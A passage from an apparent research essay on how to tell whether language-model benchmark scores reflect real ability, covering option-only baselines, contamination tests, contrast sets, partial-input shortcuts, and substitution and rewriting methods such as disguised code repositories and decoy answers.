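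Shuffling the options made almost no difference, which rules out a simple preference for certain positions. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions on the same subject had a much larger effect, lowering Qwen2-72B's MMLU score from 48.8% to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised particular combinations of options, a kind of memorisation that the 2024 prompts could not detect.

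But replacing the wrong options also removes other clues. If random science answers replaced aluminium, copper and water, no one could tell that the question was about conductivity, but plastic might also no longer be the odd one out. The drop is therefore equally consistent with inferring the question and with shortcuts based on comparing options.

Cao and colleagues also contaminated models deliberately. After they trained LLaMA-2-7B on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects, its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Most of the gain was evidently specific to the questions in its training data, though some carried over to other subjects. Contamination can therefore produce high options-only scores, but the experiment does not show that it produced those of the released models.

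Their method for detecting contaminated items can also flag uncontaminated ones by chance. It shuffles the options four times and flags an item if the model is right at least twice, which would happen 26% of the time by guessing. Removing the flagged items lowered the average HellaSwag score by 22.8 points, but some of that drop comes from removing items that the models had answered correctly.

Balepur and colleagues had interpreted question reconstruction as inference, but Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used it as a sign of memorization. They gave 12 models only the answer options for 2,576 medical examination questions. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that distinctive options could let a model infer a question it had never seen.

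Models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, perhaps because easier questions are also easier to infer. Even if every reconstruction came from memory, memory would not explain most of the scores. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, at 56% to 71% of the total. Questions it both reconstructed and answered correctly made up only 7% to 25%. These shares are only a rough guide to the role of memory, because a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was new to the model.

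### When the model has the question too

All of these experiments remove the question, but in normal use the model has it and may not need clues in the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set, a collection of items that differ only in the part that should decide the answer.

A search of 7,611 commonsense questions found pairs in which each question's correct answer was close in meaning to a wrong option for the other. Both questions in a pair were then given the two correct answers as their options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignored the question could do no better than chance, because the same options appeared twice with opposite answers. This produced 820 questions without anyone writing new ones. Three doctoral students compared a sample of them with questions whose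 answers had been paired at random, and found the wrong options in the sample significantly more plausible.

Twelve models took both the original test and the contrast set, with the questions included. If a model's rank had depended on clues in the options, it should have ranked lower on the contrast set. The rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only three or four pairs changed order.

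Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models was a "choices-only cheater". The evidence supports the slightly narrower claim that no model relied on the options much more than the others did. If all the models had relied on the options similarly, every score could have fallen without changing the ranking. The contrast items also had only two options, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on the original test.

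Still, the experiment shows why a high choices-only score is poor evidence about ordinary performance. A model that can exploit the odd one out among the options may read the question and answer it properly when the question is included. Chandak and colleagues also concede this.

Options can also help a model that reads the question. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, removing the options but keeping the question lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, similar to the result of Lin's option-free check on repositories. Some of that help is legitimate, as when a model rules out a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms.

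### Separating shortcuts from inference

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool designed to count only the harmful cases. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. The tool reports a shortcut if the majority answer is correct and the inferred question does not match the original. The language model that judges the match agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation sample.

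The rule makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, where 83% of the sampled items were answerable from the options but only 6% counted as shortcuts. Many TruthfulQA options practically restate their question, so the question is easy to infer. This doesn't contradict TurnTrout's result, because a simple trick can work on an item even if GPT-5 answers it correctly by a more legitimate method.

Across 12 benchmarks, shortcut rates included 12% for MMLU, 23% for Social IQa and 31% for HellaSwag. Luck could explain much of this, because a lucky guess counts as a shortcut if the model infers the wrong question. If three models guess independently, at least two will be right 16% of the time with four options and 26% with three, as in Social IQa. Only HellaSwag's rate is clearly higher than guessing would produce. The rule can also miss shortcuts, since a model may find the answer through one and then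 invent a question that matches the real one.

GoldenSwag, a repaired version of HellaSwag, had a shortcut rate of 34%, no better than the original's. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answer options also did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. These results come from two quite different methods, and both indicate that the repair did not remove the problem.

Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on the items flagged for shortcuts and 77% on the rest. If shortcuts inflated ordinary scores, the models should have done better on the flagged items. Removing those items changed the scores by less than a point and did not change the models' ranking.

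*BenchMarker* also checks for writing errors, such as unclear wording or more than one correct answer, and removing items with two or more of these had a larger effect:

| Model | All items | Shortcut items removed | Badly written items removed | Random removal of as many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% | 87.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% | 87.2% | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 86.2% | 96.1% | 90.9% |

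Gemini moved from third place to first. Removing items at random also raised scores, presumably because it changed the mix of benchmarks, so removing badly written items accounts for only about half of GPT-5's eight-point rise. Even so, badly written items appear to distort these benchmarks more than shortcuts do.

Removing a shortcut is the most direct way to test whether a model used it. The 2025 study of reasoning models did this with an item that asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. The study then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, and the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out. Making the same change with the question present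 would show whether the model relies on the shortcut in normal use.

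## Altering the artifact instead of removing it

A question-only baseline removes the artifact and any shortcut inside it, so a low score is weaker evidence of a sound benchmark than it seems. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that can guess an answer without the artifact may still read the artifact when given it. Researchers can address both problems by keeping the artifact and changing something in it.

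### Shortcuts that no partial input reveals

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a natural language inference dataset to show how a low baseline can mislead. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two words together gave the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
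|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so a code word alone gives no information about the label. In the extreme version, the dataset consists of only these nine pairs. A model that sees both halves can then score 100% by learning nine combinations, without understanding a sentence, even though a model that sees only one half can do no better than chance.

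Real data can contain such patterns too. On SNLI, a classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% from the full input. Researchers had called the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong "hard" because they thought these required the premise. These made up 29.9% of the test set, so the 4.5-point gain from adding the noun equals about 15% of them.

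In one case the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because several training examples had a child smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a person. That seems fair for "camera", but their other example pairs "train" with the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, where the noun is at least some evidence about the label. The 15% probably includes some reasonable inferences as well as shortcuts.

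A more recent benchmark has a much larger giveaway. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a language-model judge reads the log of an agent's run and names the step that caused it to fail. In 311 runs by a text-game agent, the benchmark's designers had inserted the errors, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. A judge without the log would have to guess among 30 steps, so a question-only baseline would have scored low and failed to reveal the problem.

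### Changing the fact that decides the answer

Substitution keeps the artifact but changes the fact that determines the answer. Suppose a repository keeps its middleware in a list, and a researcher rewrites it to use a compile-time macro. An agent that reads the code should change its answer, while one that relies on general knowledge will still choose the list. If both agents could answer the original question without the repository, both have zero lift on it, so lift does not distinguish them. Lin's relabelling was an accidental version of this test, and finders usually chose the specified answer even where the code did not implement it.

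Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took natural language inference examples that a weak model had labelled correctly, either from partial input or from short word sequences, and edited the context so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a lush green field in the original premise and on an ox in the middle of the Sahara in the edited one, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

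A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old label and be wrong. The full-input model gave the new label on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, although a model of the same type could score 70% on the ordinary test without the premise. A high partial-input score therefore shows only that a model could ignore the context. The full-input model scored 91% on the ordinary test, however, and only 42% on edited examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Shortcuts may have caused some of these errors, or the edited examples may have been harder.

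Substitution can also change the conclusion drawn from a question-only baseline about individual answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had models answer questions from retrieved passages, then replaced a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. For 220 of Qwen2.5-7B's claims, the model could also produce the original value without the passages, so a question-only baseline would classify these claims as not needing them. Yet the model followed the edited passages on 191 of the 220 (87%).

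### True and decoy answers for search agents

An agent that can search may find a benchmark's answers during the test. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) use "success provenance" to mean whether a correct answer depended on information found this way. Finding the answer in an agent's search history proves only that the agent saw it, so they tested whether the score changed with that answer.

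Luo and Peng's agents answered HotpotQA questions by searching a small set of documents under three conditions. In the first, the documents were the benchmark's own. In the second, one document had an added sentence that stated the correct answer. In the third, Luo and Peng replaced the answer in that sentence with a decoy of roughly the same type and length, taken from another question. They could write a suitable sentence for 135 of 150 questions.

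One question asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Given the benchmark's own documents, Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong people. It answered correctly when the added sentence named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and answered "Oldham County" when the sentence named Oldham County instead.

Each agent answered every question through four interfaces that searched the same documents, so the 540 runs per condition covered only 135 independent questions. A harder version with 36 questions split each answer between two documents. For example, one document listed a film as dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and the other defined that key as Sam Phillips.

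| Version and model | Original documents | True answer added | Decoy added | True minus decoy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 (19.6 to 32.4) |
| One document, Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 (18.0 to 30.2) |
| One document, Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 (13.5 to 24.8) |
| Two documents, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 72.2% | 60.4% | 11.8 (2.8 to 21.5) |
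| Two documents, Qwen2.5-32B | 79.9% | 84.0% | 69.4% | 14.6 (5.6 to 25.0) |

Scores clearly depended on whether the added value was correct. The decoy condition matters because any added text can change how an agent searches and answers. In a separate check with closely matched wording, Llama failed 80 of the 135 questions with the original documents. Adding the true answer fixed 43.8% of those failures, and adding the decoy, which could not have supplied the answer, fixed 13.8%. Without the decoy condition, recoveries like these would have looked like an effect of the leaked answer.

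As Luo and Peng point out, the last column combines the benefit of a true answer with the harm from a false one. For Qwen2.5-32B in the two-document version, the true answer raised the score by only 4.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, while the decoy lowered it by about 10. This result shows that the model used the added information, but it is weak evidence that a leaked answer would inflate its score.

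Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points with the original documents, but scored 0.6 points below it when the true answer was available. The leak helped the stronger model less because that model had fewer failures to correct.

Luo and Peng also tried to detect the leaks with a score that was high when a single document contained the words of both the question and the agent's answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this score separated leaked successes from ordinary ones at 0.93 to 0.97 in the one-document version. In the two-document version, the separation fell to 0.38 and 0.14, which means leaked successes tended to score lower than ordinary ones. Searching for a single document that matches both the question and the answer can therefore miss a leak that affects benchmark results.

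### How substitution goes wrong

The result of a substitution depends on how believable the false fact is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original date in 4.6% of the cases they could classify. The rate rose to 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. None of these is the true rate at which the model answers from memory, because a model may ignore an implausible passage when it would have followed a plausible one.

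Traces of the original fact can also remain. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles. If they changed the year to 2029 in a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", a model could still read the correct year in the title, and its answer would count as memory. Editing the titles and dropping questions that contained the original value roughly halved the measured rates.

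Some models detect the edit. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false value and the value learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong. This is arguably the best possible response, but it fits neither of the test's two categories. Smaller Qwen models almost never responded this way, so the problem may become more common as researchers test stronger models.

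The grading can also fail. In another version of their audit, Luo and Peng stated the true answer in a different form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", but the grader still compared answers with the original form. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.5 points lower with the true answer available than with the original documents, possibly because it copied a form that the grader marked wrong.

### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

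Chen and colleagues' staged recall test found evidence of leakage for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They did not run the test on issues too new for the models to have seen, though doing so would have shown how often their experts mistook a good guess for recall.

Nor does the recall test show whether memory raises scores. To test that, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises a repository but leaves its behaviour and its bug unchanged. It makes four kinds of change:

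- A language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement has been lost.
- A translation layer renames the project's own files, classes and functions. For instance, it may show `QuerySet` as `LedgerSuite`, and it translates the agent's commands back before they run.
- Functions and classes within a file appear in a different order wherever the program allows it.
- A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

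After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests that exposed the bug still failed. They made both kinds of change only to files or code involved in the correct fix, which saved resources but might also have drawn attention to the code that needed fixing.

| Model | Original repository | Renaming only | All four changes | Total fall, in points |
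|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | Not run | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its larger drop is not comparable with the others. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

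One Django issue, in which Django was overwriting display methods that users had defined, shows why names matter. In the original repository, the agent searched for the familiar method name, which led straight to the relevant files, and it finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it took 217 actions to arrive at the same patch. For the two models whose actions the researchers analysed in detail, more than 80% of the additional actions involved exploring the repository rather than editing or testing it.

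### Whether the rewritten tasks were harder

A simpler explanation for the falls could be that the altered code is harder to understand. The name `QuerySet` helps even a reader who has never seen Django, because it suggests a set of query results, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests something else. Passing the same tests proves that two versions behave alike, but not that they are equally easy to understand.

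Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same changes to 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model cannot have memorised those fixes, so if the changes make any repository harder to work with, its success rate should fall there too. It solved 17.27% of the issues, or 19 of them, in both versions. On this reasoning, the effect of familiarity is:

fall on old tasks − fall on new tasks = 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points

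This calculation assumes that the changes would lower the score by the same number of points on both sets. But the new tasks were already much harder, so there were fewer successes to lose. On the old tasks, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes after the changes. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been four or five issues, or about 4 points. If ten issues had changed result between the two versions, five in each direction, the margin of error would have been about 5.6 points. The unchanged score is encouraging, but it does not rule out a moderate increase in difficulty.

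The effort figures are more convincing. Together, the four changes raised GPT-5.4-mini's number of actions by 76% on the old tasks and 8% on the new ones, and its input tokens by 255% and 22%. If confusing names were the whole problem, both sets should have shown large increases. However, the two sets come from different benchmarks, and only one model attempted both.

Even a clean result would not show that the models had memorised the fixes. Renaming everything in the project would also slow down an experienced Django developer, whose knowledge of the codebase is legitimate.

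In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that accuracy can fall after rewriting even if a model was not reciting answers. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics with invented ones, using rules to keep totals and timelines consistent. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points across nine models. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on the invented versions repeated the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to help models reason in some way other than recalling the answer, or invented names may make a text harder to follow.

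### Comparing removal, substitution and rewriting

| Method | Cost | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | One more run, with no new material | Nothing else changes when the artifact is missing | It misses shortcuts inside the artifact and cannot show whether a model used the artifact |
| Substitution | An edit and a check for each question | Only the deciding fact changes, and the model trusts it as much as the original | The false fact may be implausible or conflict with strong knowledge, or traces of the true one may remain |
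| Rewriting | Extensive editing and checking, and often longer runs | The new version is as easy to understand as the old one | Unfamiliar or misleading names may add difficulty |

Tighidet and colleagues spent about 200 hours preparing their 100 documents, and people had to correct almost half the questions and answers that a language model had drafted. Substitution usually needs fewer edits, but it does not suit every question. Abbas and colleagues found a value they could replace in about 70% of answers on their main dataset, but in only 17% to 22% on two others.

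Substitution also mixes real facts with invented ones, which complete rewriting avoids. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers in a document, accuracy fell until about half had changed, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. The mixture seems to be harder for a model than a fully invented document, so it may partly explain errors after substitution.

The methods agree when a model relies on a shortcut that a partial input can reveal. Xu and Gao fine-tuned judges on the benchmark in which the agent's reasoning stopped at the error, and these judges scored almost 100%. When plausible reasoning was added after the error, so that the stopping point no longer revealed its location, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned, lost 4 and 9 points. A simple classifier that could not see where the reasoning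 stopped also lost 9 points, so these two judges probably made little use of the shortcut. The added reasoning showed which judges depended on the shortcut, while the partial-input test had shown only that it existed.

Rewriting and substitution can give opposite verdicts on the same model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested a small model on questions about scientific papers before and after training it to imitate a larger one:

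| Version of the paper | Desired response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original answer | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Reworded, same meaning | Original answer | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Deciding fact changed | New answer | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Deciding fact deleted | Decline to answer | 22.0% | 14.4% |

The first two rows suggest that the model had become better at reading papers, but the last two suggest that it had become less responsive to their content. Of the questions it answered correctly from the original paper, the model kept its old answer on 35.8% after the relevant fact was changed, up from 20.1%. Rewording could not expose this problem because the reworded paper still agreed with the model's prior.

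The rise was about 20 points on questions where the untrained model had most strongly favoured the original answer without the paper, and about 5 points where its preference was weakest. A model is most likely to ignore a changed fact on questions it can already answer, so a question-only run is an easy way to decide where substitution is most worth the effort.
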